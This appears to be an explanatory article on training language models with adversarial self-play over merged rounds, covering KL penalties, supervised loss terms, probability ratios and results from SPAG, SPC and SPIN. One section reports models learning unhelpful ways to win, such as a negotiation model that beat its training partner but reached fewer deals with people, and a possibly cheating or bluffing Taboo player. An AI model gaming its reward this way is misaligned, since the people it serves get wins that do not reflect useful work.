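# Training language models on merged self-play rounds: KL penalties, supervised losses and stability

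## How models are trained on games from earlier rounds

Adversarial self-play trains two language models by having them compete. In *SPC* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), one model rewrites a step of a correct maths solution to introduce a subtle error, and a second model, the critic, tries to spot it. The winner gets +1, the loser gets −1, and both models then train on the games they have played.

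Training proceeds in rounds. During a round, fixed copies of the models play thousands of games, and the weights change only after a program has scored and stored them. The updated models play the next round. By the second or third round, developers can train on the newest games alone or combine games from several rounds into one training set, known as merged data. Merging makes more use of games that take a lot of computation to produce, but a model then also learns from moves that earlier versions of itself made against opponents that training has since replaced.

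### The vocabulary of a round

Given a prompt, a language model assigns a probability to every response it could give. In reinforcement learning, which trains a model on scores rather than on examples to copy, this distribution is called the model's *policy*. A checkpoint is a copy of the model's weights saved at some moment, and the checkpoint that wrote a stored response is that response's *behaviour policy*. Games from a single round have one behaviour policy for each role, while data merged from different rounds can have several for each role.

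Rewards in these games are usually *zero-sum*, meaning that one side gains whatever the other loses. This keeps the scoring simple, but it also makes a model's score depend on how strong its opponent is. A critic that wins 80% of its games may be skilled, or its opponent may be weak.

The update uses each response's *advantage*, which is its reward minus a baseline, typically the average reward. Training makes responses with a positive advantage more probable and responses with a negative advantage less probable, in proportion to the size of the advantage. For example, if a win earns 1, a loss earns −1 and the critic wins 60% of a batch, its average reward is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × (−1) = 0.2. A win then has an advantage of +0.8 and a loss has an advantage of −1.2, so a single loss has a larger effect on the update than a single win.

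In *online* training, the model being trained generates new responses after every update. In *offline* training, it learns from a stored set of responses that doesn't change during training. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) treated the two as ends of a scale, based on the number of weight updates between refreshes of the generating model. Online training refreshes that model after every update, offline training never does, and they called everything in between semi-online.

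Their results show how far offline training falls behind online training. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with direct preference optimisation, a method that learns from pairs of a better and a worse response. On MATH500, a benchmark of competition maths problems, the model started at 47.4%. Offline training raised its score to 53.7%, while refreshing every 100 updates raised it to 58.9% and refreshing after every update raised it to 58.7%. The difference between the last two scores is well inside the margin of error. On a chat benchmark judged by GPT-4o, the win rate was 39.4% after offline training, 61.1% with a refresh every ten updates and 62.8% with online training. In the chat experiments, refreshing only every 100 updates made training too unstable to use.

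Self-play in rounds falls between offline and online training, usually with a long gap between data refreshes. Merging old rounds moves it closer to offline training because part of the data is never refreshed. The experiments by Lanchantin and colleagues don't show how much this harms training in a game, because they had no opponent. In self-play, the opponent's moves become outdated along with the learner's.

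### Why groups train offline anyway

Models are trained on games from earlier rounds because generating new ones is slow. A language model writes a response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, whereas training can process all the tokens of a finished response in parallel. In *TAILROLL*, Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues (2026) found that generation took 50% to 76% of each reinforcement-learning step in models of 14 and 32 billion parameters, and that the share rose with the length of the responses.

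Other measurements are higher. *History Rhymes* (2025) reports that generation took 91% of the time for a maths model and 84% for a code model when responses could reach 16,000 tokens, and more than 95% at 32,000 tokens or above. *SortedRL* (2026) reports that generation took 70% of computing resources at 16,000 tokens. Differences in hardware and software probably explain much of the spread, but generation takes at least half in every case.

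If training has to wait for a whole batch of responses, a few very long ones leave most of the generating machines idle after they finish their own. In one workload that Gholipour and colleagues studied, the median response had 77 tokens and the 99th percentile had 2,664. Some systems let training continue on responses that are a few updates old. This keeps the trainer working, but the generating machines can still sit idle. In the same workload, the share of time they spent idle rose from 17% with fresh responses to 27% when responses could be two updates old.

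Games with several turns add another delay, since neither player can reply before the other has finished. Cheng, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Self-playing Adversarial Language Game Enhances LLM Reasoning*, gave this as their reason for training offline on a word-guessing game. Each game still takes as much work to generate, but offline training lets developers generate all the games in one parallel batch, without stopping to copy new weights to the generating machines. Merged data is attractive because it reuses games, so fewer need to be generated.

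### The objective

Most of the systems in this field can be described with one formula. The model's weights θ should maximise

J(θ) = E[R] − β · KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref) + α · E_SFT[log π_θ(y | x)]

This objective is the average game reward, minus β times the distance from a reference model, plus α times the log-likelihood of trusted example responses. π_θ is the policy in training, and π_ref is the reference model, an earlier checkpoint whose weights stay fixed during the update. The x and y in the last term are a prompt and a response from an ordinary supervised fine-tuning (SFT) dataset. Maximising that term is the same as minimising the usual SFT loss. The coefficients β and α set how much the distance penalty and the SFT term count relative to the game reward.

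The first term, E[R], is the average reward of responses the current model would give, but the stored games contain responses from older checkpoints. The update therefore multiplies each response's contribution by a *probability ratio*, which is the response's probability under the current model divided by its probability under the behaviour policy that generated it.

KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. For each possible response, take the logarithm of its new probability divided by its reference probability, then average these logarithms with the new probabilities as weights:

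KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref) = Σ_y π_θ(y | x) · ln[π_θ(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]

Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses. The reference model gives each 50%, and training has moved the model to 73% and 27%. The first response contributes 0.73 × ln(0.73/0.50), about 0.276, and the second contributes 0.27 × ln(0.27/0.50), about −0.166. The KL divergence is their sum, about 0.11 nats, the nat being the unit for natural logarithms. Two identical distributions would give zero, and a move to 100% and 0% would give ln 2, about 0.69.

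If the first response wins (+1) and the second loses (−1), moving from 50/50 to 73/27 raises the average reward from 0 to 0.46. With β = 0.1, the weight that Chen and colleagues used, the penalty for that move is 0.011. The penalty therefore barely restrains the model in this toy game, and stopping it at 73/27 would take a β of about 2. But real responses are much longer, and the KL of a whole response adds up over its tokens. If each of 100 tokens shifted as much as in the example, the total would be 11 nats and the penalty 1.1, which is more than the reward for a win. The effect of a given β therefore depends on how long the responses are and whether the code sums the KL over tokens or averages it.

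KL also doesn't measure whether the model has improved. Putting 73% of the probability on the losing response would produce the same 0.11 nats. KL measures *drift*, the gradual movement away from the starting model, and some drift is a normal part of learning.

A supervised term can help preserve abilities that the KL penalty alone does not protect well. The best early evidence comes from *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), in which Ouyang, Wu and colleagues trained the InstructGPT models with an objective of the same form. Their reward came from a model of human preferences instead of a game, and their log-likelihood term used general text from GPT-3's training data. Models trained with the KL penalty but without that term did worse than GPT-3 on several public benchmarks, including reading comprehension and French-to-English translation. Adding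 the term greatly reduced these declines, and human raters liked the answers about as much as before. A plausible explanation is that the penalty acts only on the prompts used in reinforcement learning, so it gives weak protection to abilities those prompts don't use. The same would apply to a penalty computed only on game prompts.

### What can go wrong

Three different failures tend to go under the name of instability, and a cure for one need not help with the others.

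The first is instability in the strict sense, where the update itself breaks down. Lanchantin and colleagues often saw learning suddenly diverge. Raising epsilon, a small constant in the Adam optimiser, made this rarer. They argued that when epsilon is too small, updates stay large even where the gradient is close to zero, so noise changes the model's weights. Cheng and colleagues had trouble with the data instead, because responses with negative advantages could destabilise training and damage the model's general use of language. Failures like these often show in the training curves.

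A model can lose abilities that its training never exercises, even while its training curves look excellent. When Lanchantin and colleagues trained their Llama model on chat alone, its win rate on the chat benchmark rose from 32.0% to 62.8%, but its MATH500 score fell from 47.4% to 35.0%. Someone looking only at the chat reward would not have noticed the drop. Training on chat and maths together gave 65.6% on chat and 57.3% on MATH500, so the model could improve at chat without getting worse at maths.

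Finally, models in the two roles can learn ways of winning that aren't useful. In *Deal or No Deal?*, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) trained a small model to negotiate over books, hats and balls by playing against a fixed partner. It learned to beat that partner by 7.1 points to 4.2. Against people, it averaged 4.3 points, while the model it started from averaged 4.7, because fewer of its negotiations ended in a deal. That game was only partly competitive, but strictly adversarial games have the same weakness. When Chen and colleagues trained their error-planting model without counting harmless "errors" as failures, the share of its planted errors that derailed a solver fell from 21.5% before any self-play to 12.1%. Cheng and colleagues left open whether their models had learned to cheat or bluff.

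Self-play can also cycle, with each new version of an agent beating the one before it but no overall progress. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), a post about its system for the strategy game StarCraft II, illustrates this with rock-paper-scissors. An agent that favours rock loses to one that has learned paper, which loses to one that has learned scissors, which loses to rock again.

The ablations in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) show that a headline score can easily fail to reflect this. Plain self-play reached an Elo rating of 1,519, barely below the 1,540 of a version that also played past opponents. But the agents' win rates against their own toughest past versions averaged 46% for plain self-play and 71% when training included past opponents.

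### Where the safeguards come from

Both safeguards are older than today's language models. In *Sequence Tutor*, Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016) trained networks to write melodies and molecular formulas for a reward, reduced by the KL divergence from a fixed copy trained on real data. They wanted to preserve what the network had learned from the data and keep its output varied. Lewis and colleagues used supervised examples for a similar purpose. When they updated both negotiating models, the dialogue drifted away from human language, so they froze one and made a supervised update after every four reinforcement-learning updates. AlphaStar combined past opponents with a penalty for diverging from a policy that imitated human players. In a simplified test, Vinyals and colleagues found that adding this penalty to an agent initialised from human play raised its rating from 1,020 to 1,400.

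AlphaStar is a limited precedent for training on merged data because its agents learned from new games, even when their opponents were old. The main agents played 35% of their games against current agents, 50% against past ones, and most of the rest against opponents they could no longer beat. Vinyals and colleagues updated the weights on the game-playing machines every ten seconds and trained on each stored stretch of play only twice. Even with this short delay, correcting for the difference between the current policy and the one that had played made learning more stable. In merged-round training, the delay for games from earlier rounds is at least one full round.

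## One round from start to finish: the Adversarial Taboo procedure

Training is simplest when each round uses only its own games. The most fully described recipe of this kind is SPAG (Self-Playing Adversarial language Game), which Cheng and colleagues built around their word-guessing game. They tested it on LLaMA-2-7B and Baichuan-2-13B, open models from 2023 that are weak by current standards, so the scores are now mostly of historical interest. The procedure is still worth knowing in detail because merging rounds changes only some of its steps.

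### The game and its judge

In Adversarial Taboo, one player (the attacker) receives a secret target word and tries to get the other player (the defender) to say it. The attacker can talk about anything related to the word but may not say it. The defender can win by guessing the word and announcing it with a fixed phrase, but loses if the guess is wrong. Each turn consists of one utterance from each player, and the game is a tie if the turns run out before either player wins.

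In one sample game the target word was "momentum", and the attacker asked which property of a ball keeps it moving in the same direction. The defender correctly answered "momentum" and lost because it had said the target word. In another game the target was "panda". The attacker described a black-and-white animal native to China, the defender asked twice for more clues, and on the third turn it guessed correctly.

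A program picks the winner by matching text. For each target word, it lists the plural and the forms with endings such as "-ing" and "-ed". An attacker who uses any of these forms has broken the rules. A defender who uses one in an ordinary statement loses. If the defender makes a guess, the program checks it. Scoring 50,000 games this way takes almost no compute and involves no learned judge that the players could fool. The matching is crude, though. In a game with the target "vaccine", the defender said "vaccination" on the first turn without losing, then won a turn later by guessing "vaccine".

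### Learning the rules from GPT-4

The open models couldn't reliably follow the rules, so Cheng and colleagues first trained them to imitate GPT-4. They had GPT-4 play against itself, one game for each of 30,000 common English words, with a turn limit drawn at random between three and eight. They then split the games by winner and trained the model only on the winner's utterances. A KL penalty with weight 0.1 kept the model close to its original checkpoint, so it wouldn't overfit to the game and lose its general language ability.

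This stage needed less data than was collected. Reasoning scores improved little beyond 5,000 target words in tests ranging from 1,000 to 30,000.

### Playing and scoring a round

A self-play round begins with a frozen copy of the current model. The copy plays both roles in one game of up to five turns for each of 50,000 target words. The prompt alone sets its role, and only the attacker's prompt contains the target word. Unlike in SPC, a single set of weights learns both roles. The long word list makes the conversations cover many topics, and Cheng and colleagues also used GPT-4 to reword the prompts in eight ways to keep the model from overfitting to one wording.

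A finished game has a single result, but the update needs a number for every utterance. Cheng and colleagues reasoned that later moves have more to do with the final guess or mistake, so they gave those moves more of the credit. If a game lasts T turns, the winner's move on turn t receives

r_t = (1 − γ) · γ^(T−t) / (1 − γ^(T+1))

where γ, the decay, is 0.8. Each move therefore gets 80% of the credit of the move after it. The loser's moves get the same numbers with a minus sign, and all moves in a tied game get zero.

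The "panda" game lasted three turns and the defender won, so the denominator is 1 − 0.8⁴ = 0.5904 and the defender's moves receive:

| Turn | Defender's move | Calculation | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Asks for more clues | 0.2 × 0.64 / 0.5904 | 0.217 |
| 2 | Asks for another hint | 0.2 × 0.80 / 0.5904 | 0.271 |
| 3 | Guesses "panda" | 0.2 × 1 / 0.5904 | 0.339 |

These rewards add up to 0.827, although Cheng and colleagues meant every win to total 1. The formula's denominator is for a game with T + 1 turns instead of T. Replacing it with 1 − γ^T gives 0.262, 0.328 and 0.410, which do add up to 1. The error is largest for short games. With the printed formula, a one-turn win totals 0.556 and a five-turn win 0.911. The error weakens the reinforcement of each winning move but does not reverse it.

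Cheng and colleagues pointed out that this reward encourages players to finish quickly. The preference appears in the rewards for individual moves, not in the totals, which are slightly higher for long wins under the printed formula. An opening move that wins immediately gets 0.556, while the opening move of a five-turn win gets 0.111, so the update reinforces the quick winner's opening about five times as strongly.

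Turning rewards into advantages normally also involves estimating how much each move changed the player's expected result. Cheng and colleagues skipped this step by assuming that the expected result is zero in every position, because both players are the same model and so equally skilled. A move's advantage is then its reward. The assumption is reasonable at the start of a game, provided attackers and defenders win about equally often, but much less reasonable later on. Once the attacker had mentioned a black-and-white animal from China, the defender was surely the favourite, yet its two requests for more clues receive credit as if they had helped it win. Harmless or even bad habits can receive credit in the same way if they are common in games the player wins.

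### The loss, term by term

The model then trains on the scored games by minimising

L = −½ · E_A[Σ_t ρ_t · A_t − β · KL(π_θ ‖ π_old)] − ½ · E_D[Σ_t ρ_t · A_t − β · KL(π_θ ‖ π_old)] − α · E_SFT[log π_θ(y | x)]

E_A is an average over the games the attacker won, and its sum runs over the attacker's utterances. E_D is the same for the defender. A_t is the advantage of an utterance, ρ_t is its probability ratio, and π_old is the frozen copy that played the round.

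The loss multiplies each move's advantage by the ratio of the move's probability under the model to its probability under the frozen copy. At the start of training the two are identical, so every ratio is 1. If training makes the "panda" guess 1.2 times as probable as it was, that guess contributes 1.2 × 0.339, or about 0.407. Every advantage in the two averages is positive, so this part of the loss only makes winning moves more probable. At first it amounts to imitation learning on the model's own wins, with extra weight on the later moves. PPO, the standard reinforcement-learning algorithm that Cheng and colleagues drew on, also clips the ratio, which removes the incentive to push it beyond a set range. SPAG's printed loss has no clipping, so the KL penalty, the SFT term, a low learning rate and a single pass over the games have to keep the model from moving too far.

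Cheng and colleagues trained only on the winner's moves because negative advantages had made training unstable, plausibly since lowering a probability has no natural stopping point. This discards a lot of data. Only the defender's three utterances are kept from the "panda" game, so the attacker gets no direct training signal that its first clue gave too much away. It can learn this only from subtler openings that won other games.

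The two halves also carry equal weight no matter how many games each role won. If defenders won 40,000 games and attackers 10,000, each attacker win would count four times as much as each defender win. This keeps the weaker role in the training signal, but when one role dominates, a few lucky wins by the other can have a large influence.

The KL penalty has a weight β of 0.2 in self-play. Its reference model is the copy that played the round, whereas in the imitation stage it was the original model. By the third round, the penalty therefore measures distance from the model that came out of round two, not from the model that began self-play.

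The SFT loss has a weight α of 0.5 and uses examples from Alpaca, a set of 52,000 instructions with responses generated by a GPT-3 model. The games and the KL reference both change every round, so Alpaca is the only fixed target in the loss.

The settings of the two stages compare as follows:

| | Imitation | Each self-play round |
|---|---|---|
| Player | GPT-4 | Latest checkpoint |
| Target words | 30,000 | 50,000 |
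| Turn limit | 3 to 8 | 5 |
| Training moves | Winner's, equally weighted within a game | Winner's, later moves weighted more |
| KL reference | Original model | Copy that played the round |
| KL weight | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| SFT weight | No separate term | 0.5 |
| Learning rate | 0.000005 | 0.000002 |

Anyone implementing SPAG from the published formulas should check two signs. In the imitation loss, the KL term has the wrong sign, so minimising the loss as printed would push the model away from its reference. The appendix on advantages also has an extra minus sign for the defender, which would make a winning defender's moves less probable. In both cases, the surrounding text makes the intended sign clear.

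After one pass over the data, the updated model replaces the frozen copy and plays another 50,000 games, which replace the old ones. So in every SPAG round, the checkpoint that generated the stored responses is also the KL reference and the starting point for training. With merged data, these can be different checkpoints, and a developer has to choose each separately.

### Results over three rounds

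Cheng and colleagues ran three rounds and tested each checkpoint on eight benchmarks. Seven test different kinds of reasoning, and the eighth, MMLU, is a broad multiple-choice exam that they used to check general ability. They combined the eight scores into a geometric mean, which is the eighth root of their product. As their main control, they continued training the imitation-trained model on Alpaca, without self-play.

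| Checkpoint | LLaMA mean | LLaMA MMLU | Baichuan mean | Baichuan MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 49.17 | 45.80 | 54.21 | 59.00 |
| After imitation | 50.22 | 46.15 | 55.45 | 58.37 |
| Imitation plus Alpaca | 51.20 | 46.50 | 55.80 | 57.45 |
| Self-play round 1 | 51.69 | 47.01 | 56.09 | 57.93 |
| Self-play round 2 | 52.19 | 47.28 | 56.52 | 57.99 |
| Self-play round 3 | 52.58 | 47.11 | 56.75 | 57.75 |

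The mean rose in every round for both models. After three rounds, LLaMA had gained 2.36 points over the imitation checkpoint, while its control had gained 0.98 without self-play. Self-play led the control by 0.49 points for LLaMA and 0.29 for Baichuan after one round, and by 1.38 and 0.95 after three.

The later leads are harder to interpret because the self-play models had trained with the Alpaca term in all three rounds and there is only one control score for each model. More Alpaca training probably doesn't explain the whole difference. When Cheng and colleagues trained the LLaMA base model on Alpaca alone, its mean rose from 48.61 after one pass to 50.82 after two, then fell to 50.08 after three. The games probably helped, but by about a point at most.

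Even that estimate comes from single runs. Cheng and colleagues reported no error bars, citing the cost of training. Some of their scores suggest that noise could matter. LLaMA's MMLU score, for example, was 35.17 after one pass over Alpaca and 44.17 after two. The steady rise in both models is better evidence than any single difference between rounds.

Cheng and colleagues also tried two word games that are not adversarial. In 20 Questions, one player guesses an object by asking yes-or-no questions, and Guess My City is a similar game about cities. After imitation and one round of self-play, LLaMA's mean was 47.79 with 20 Questions and 48.78 with Guess My City, both below the base model's 49.17. So self-play doesn't always help, even with the same loss. These results don't show that competition made the difference, because the two games also covered fewer topics and the models played only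 10,000 self-play games of each. Cheng and colleagues thought the narrow range of topics was probably the problem with Guess My City.

The one clear sign of harm is Baichuan's MMLU score, which fell from 59.00 in the base model to 57.75 after round three, while the overall mean kept rising. About half of the drop came during imitation, before any self-play. The control fell further, to 57.45, and one pass of training the base model on Alpaca alone lowered the score to 52.94. So self-play may not have caused the drop, and the Alpaca data, which was meant to protect general ability, may have contributed to it. A supervised term protects only what its examples cover, and Alpaca's responses came from a model that was already old at the time.

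The models also became better at the game. Cheng and colleagues had each checkpoint play GPT-4 on 168 test words, once in each role, and the checkpoints' win rate rose with every round of training. When the checkpoints played one another, later ones were harder to beat as defenders.

Over the same rounds, games took fewer turns and utterances became shorter. Successful training should reduce the number of turns, because the reward is higher for quick wins. But fewer turns could reflect either sharper questions and better guesses, or just defenders that guess earlier and attackers that give more away. The shorter utterances are harder to explain, since the reward depends on the number of turns, not words. They are a form of drift, and the averages alone don't show whether it did any harm.

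In one game played by the round-three LLaMA model, the target word was "ray". On its last two turns, the attacker asked nearly the same, almost meaningless question about visible light, and the defender then guessed "rays" and won. A single game proves little, but the win rate can clearly rise even when some of the conversation is poor.

### The coefficients were tested for one round

Cheng and colleagues chose their coefficients by comparing the geometric mean at different values. In the imitation stage, they tried KL weights from 0 to 0.4 and got the best results at about 0.1. In self-play, the best KL weight was about 0.2, and raising the SFT weight above 0.5 brought little benefit. Adding self-play games helped, but less than adding GPT-4 games had in the imitation stage.

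All of the self-play comparisons stop after the first round, so they help with choosing a starting weight but don't show whether that weight would keep drift from building up over several rounds. A weight that seems suitable after one update could let the model drift too far after five, or it could limit the model's later improvement.

The coefficient tests also don't help in choosing a reference model, because they stopped after round one. In that round, the copy that plays the games is the checkpoint from before self-play, so a fixed reference and a previous-round reference are the same model. They differ only from round two onward.

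### How the recipe did elsewhere

Other groups have since tried all or part of the recipe on newer models, with less impressive results. In *Enhancing Language Agent Strategic Reasoning through Self-Play in Adversarial Games*, Zhang, Rong and colleagues (2025) used SPAG as a baseline for Qwen2-7B on six board, card and dice games, including Connect Four and Liar's Dice. SPAG raised the model's average win rate against a random player, a search program, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from 32.17% to 41.70%, but simply imitating the moves from won games raised it to 43.50%, and their own method, SCO-PAL, raised it to 50.08%.

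Zhang and colleagues attribute part of SPAG's weakness to its hand-set reward decay. SCO-PAL instead scores a move by how often it led to a win when the model played it in the same position. Their ablation suggests that this change made only a small difference. With a discounted reward, SCO-PAL still reached 48.66%, so the reward accounts for perhaps 1.4 of the 8.4 points between the methods. SCO-PAL also learns from bad moves, using a loss designed for examples labelled good or bad. This may explain more of the gain, in which case discarding losing moves made SPAG more stable but considerably weaker.

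The gap was also much smaller when the trained models played each other, with SCO-PAL winning 52.69% against SPAG. SCO-PAL's reward would be hard to use in Taboo because two conversations rarely reach exactly the same point, whereas positions in Connect Four recur across games, so a program can count how often a move wins.

Wang, Duan and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment closer to the original in *Foresight Optimization for Strategic Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They reused 23,000 of SPAG's GPT-4 games, added 9,000 from newer models, and trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-14B to imitate the winners. They then ran offline self-play with a decaying reward and a KL penalty, but replaced SPAG's loss with PPO's clipped update. They tested the models on seven game-theory tasks that were not used in training, such as bidding in an auction.

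For Llama, imitation raised the average score from about 52 to 56.47, and self-play with PPO added 0.20. For Qwen, the average was 58.03 after imitation and 59.91 after self-play. Qwen's gain from imitation is unclear because the printed average for the untrained model is 51.49, but the seven scores beside it average 57.75. If the individual scores are right, imitation added about 0.3 points and self-play added 1.9. Wang and colleagues got larger gains from self-play on the same Taboo data after changing the update to account for how the opponent would adapt, reaching 59.13 with Llama and 61.66 with Qwen.

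## Merging rounds: which games, which opponent, which checkpoint

SPAG discards its games after every round. Anyone who merges rounds instead has to choose which old games to keep, which checkpoints should play each other to produce new ones, and which checkpoint to train on the merged games. These choices can matter more than the amount of data. In SPC, a self-play critic by Chen and colleagues, one way of adding a second round undid most of the first round's gain, while another improved on it slightly.

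### How SPC makes and scores its games

Both players start as copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and each learns its role from supervised examples. The generator, which plants the errors, trains on 13,000 examples of a correct maths step changed into a wrong one. Chen and colleagues took the steps from PRM800K, a dataset of human-labelled solution steps, and had GPT-4 choose one of five error types and write out the change. The critic trains on 21,800 short critiques. A small reasoning model wrote long critiques, GPT-4o condensed them, and the researchers kept only those that agreed with the human labels.

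In a game, a third model, the solver, first works through a maths problem. The generator then rewrites one step from a solution that reached the right answer. The solver, rather than a person, checks the new step by finishing the problem several times from the original step and several times from the rewritten one. The rewrite counts as a valid error only if the solver succeeds at least 75% of the time from the original step and never from the rewritten one. Only valid errors go on to the critic.

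This check measures how much a step lowers the solver's success, rather than whether the step is false. A false step fails the check if the solver notices and repairs it. A correct but confusing step could in principle pass, though requiring such a large drop in success should make this rare. Like the word matching in Taboo, the check needs no learned judge, but it requires many extra solver runs for each planted error.

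Chen and colleagues then selected games in fixed ratios. Half of the critic's examples are right verdicts and half are wrong ones. Some of them judge genuine correct steps, so the critic can't do well by calling everything an error. The generator's examples are split equally among three kinds of rewrite: those that failed to derail the solver, those that derailed it but were caught by the critic, and those that derailed it and that the critic missed. Only the last kind earns +1. The first round produced 6,400 examples for the critic and 6,000 for the generator.

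The ratios determine the advantages because the baseline is the average reward. The critic's average is zero, so a win has an advantage of +1 and a loss −1. The generator's average is (1 − 1 − 1)/3, or about −0.33, so a win has an advantage of +1.33 and a loss −0.67. The KL penalty then adjusts these numbers. With fixed ratios, a critic that wins 87% of its games still trains on as many losses as wins, so the update doesn't reflect the win rate.

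Both models train offline with a KL penalty against the initial policy, weighted at 0.1, and an SFT loss weighted at 0.15. Chen and colleagues added the SFT loss for stability, but they report no run that omits either the SFT loss or the KL penalty. They also don't say which examples the SFT loss used, though it was probably the supervised examples from the first stage.

The critic writes four critiques for each planted error, and when some are right and some wrong, the right ones are paired with the wrong ones on the same step. The effect of this pairing was tested separately. In the first round, training on pairs raised the critic's score on ProcessBench, a benchmark of human-labelled maths steps, from 70.8% to 76.8%, while training without them raised it to 75.0%.

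### Two ways to add a second round

Chen and colleagues call the models Sneaky-0 and Critic-0 before self-play and Sneaky-1 and Critic-1 after one round. For the second round, they first had the two updated models play each other. They merged these games with those from round one and trained a critic on both, but its score fell to 72.0%.

They then had Sneaky-1 play the original critic instead, merged those games with round one's, and retrained Critic-0 on the merged set. The new round added 6,800 critic examples, bringing the total to about 13,200. The resulting model, Critic-2, scored 77.7%.

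| Critic | Games in its training set | Generator's win rate in the newest games | Who wrote the critiques | ProcessBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critic-0 | None | – | – | 70.8% |
| Critic-1 | Sneaky-0 v Critic-0 | 20.6% | Critic-0 | 76.8% |
| Failed merge | Round one, plus Sneaky-1 v Critic-1 | 13.2% | Critic-0 and Critic-1 | 72.0% |
| Critic-2 | Round one, plus Sneaky-1 v Critic-0 | 32.5% | Critic-0 | 77.7% |

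The fall is much too large to be sampling noise, since the standard error of a score on this 3,400-step test is about 0.7 points. The rise from 76.8% to 77.7% could be noise on its own, but the improvement is probably real because Critic-2 also beat Critic-1 on two other benchmarks, by 3.0 points on PRM800K's test set and by 1.7 on DeltaBench, which uses long solutions from reasoning models.

It is less clear whether merging caused the improvement. Critic-2 had about twice as much data as Critic-1, and the extra data alone may explain the difference. Chen and colleagues don't report a critic trained on 13,200 examples from round one, or one trained only on the new games.

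### Why the first merge failed

Chen and colleagues suggest that an unbalanced game led to overfitting. Sneaky-1 beat Critic-1 only 13.2% of the time, so it was too weak an opponent for the critic to learn much from.

The way critiques are paired makes this plausible. Suppose the critic writes four critiques of every planted error, each with the same chance of being wrong. If that chance is 13.2%, about 43% of the errors would produce both a right and a wrong critique, compared with about 78% if it is 32.5%. The lopsided game yields fewer pairs for the same number of planted errors. But some errors are harder than others, so the pairs would also come disproportionately from a few hard steps, and a model can easily overfit to those.

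But the first round was lopsided too. Sneaky-0 beat Critic-0 only 20.6% of the time, and training on those games produced the largest gain. It would be surprising if a game with a 20.6% win rate were very useful and one with a 13.2% win rate did serious harm. If the failed merge used the same half-and-half ratio as the rest of SPC, the imbalance also can't have done harm by changing the share of losing examples.

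Another possible explanation, inferred from the set-up and not offered by Chen and colleagues, is who wrote the critiques. In the successful merge, Critic-0 wrote the critiques in both rounds and then trained on them. For the critic, the merged set was like one large round, and every probability ratio started at 1, as in SPAG. In the failed merge, two different checkpoints had written the critiques, so whichever checkpoint trained on them, some of the data came from another model. Chen and colleagues don't say which checkpoint they started from. If it was Critic-1, it was also training on the round-one games for a second time, which would make overfitting more likely.

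Sneaky-1 planted the new errors in both merges, but a different critic answered in each. Changing the critic changed both the win rate and the origin of the critiques, so the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

The generator's results are some evidence that mismatched data is not always harmful. The group retrained Sneaky-0 on a merged set of rewrites by Sneaky-0 and Sneaky-1 to get Sneaky-2. Of Sneaky-2's rewrites, 33.6% derailed a solver, up from 21.5% before self-play. Of those that did, 30.3% fooled Critic-0, compared with 20.6% before self-play and 32.5% for Sneaky-1. Mismatched data may therefore have made the generator slightly worse, but by much less than the critic's 4.8-point loss.

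Two more runs would help settle the matter. One would train Critic-1 only on its own games against Sneaky-1, which are lopsided but match the model. The other would train Critic-1 on the games between Sneaky-1 and Critic-0, which are better balanced but come from an older critic. Each run would use roughly 7,000 examples, so neither should need much compute. Until someone tries them, the setup that produced Critic-2 is safer to copy because it avoids both problems.

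### SPIN keeps the last two rounds

SPIN (self-play fine-tuning), another well-known self-play method, also merges rounds, though its written algorithm doesn't mention it. The method comes from *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* (2024). The model responds to prompts from a supervised dataset, and training teaches it to prefer the dataset's responses to its own. The updated model then writes new responses for the next round. The "opponent" is the previous checkpoint, which always loses because the dataset's response is defined as the better one.

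The printed algorithm uses only responses from the latest checkpoint, but in the experiments each round after the first also kept the responses from the round before. The first round had 50,000 pairs and each of the next three had 100,000. Average scores on six benchmarks rose by 2.66 points in the first round and 1.32 in the second, with smaller gains after that. There is no comparison with a version that discards the older responses.

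Old responses should help here. Like SPAG, SPIN uses the previous round's checkpoint as its reference, as *Triplets Better Than Pairs* (2026) notes when it proposes a successor to SPIN. As the model learns to imitate the dataset, its responses become harder to distinguish from the dataset's. According to the paper, the advantage of the dataset responses can then gradually vanish and leave training unstable. Older responses are worse, so they keep some clear contrasts in the training set.

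Alami, Abubaker and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Regularization of Self-Play Language Models*, pointed out the difference between SPIN's algorithm and its released code, and they tested how much the older round matters. They trained gemma-2b, a model with about two billion parameters, for three rounds. In one version the losing responses came from the latest checkpoint, and in the other they came half from the latest and half from the one before. Both versions had 100,000 pairs in each round after the first, so the amount of data can't explain the result. The scores are averages over the same six benchmarks that the SPIN experiments used:

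| Round | Latest checkpoint only | Latest two checkpoints |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46.63 | 46.65 |
| 2 | 46.57 | 47.19 |
| 3 | 46.69 | 47.60 |

The model stopped improving after round one with a one-round history, but kept improving slowly with a two-round history. This is evidence that older data helps learning continue. It doesn't show that older data prevents collapse, because neither version collapsed.

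The first row shows roughly how much noise there is, because in round one both versions can draw only on the base model and so differ only by chance. Their averages differ by 0.02, but their scores on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, differ by 1.13. By round three the GSM8K gap is 3.11 points, which accounts for more than half of the difference between the averages. The two-round version also leads on four of the other five benchmarks, trailing only on MMLU. The benefit is probably real but small, and the evidence comes from a single run of each version on a small model.

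Alami and colleagues also studied a KL penalty that pulls the model towards both the base model and the previous checkpoint. They report results only for a mixing weight of w = 0.95, which puts 95% of the weight on the previous checkpoint. When w was below 0.8, the model stayed too close to the base model to improve much. They compare the method with ordinary SPIN only in radar charts of MT-Bench, a test of conversation in eight categories. The penalised models seem to do better in humanities and STEM and about the same in maths and coding. This comparison has no printed scores or repeated runs, so it is much weaker evidence than the comparison of histories.

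### Playing the average of all past opponents

A two-round history is a short version of *fictitious play*, an idea from game theory that George Brown proposed in 1951. In fictitious play, each player chooses its best response to the average of its opponent's past play, instead of to the opponent's latest strategy.

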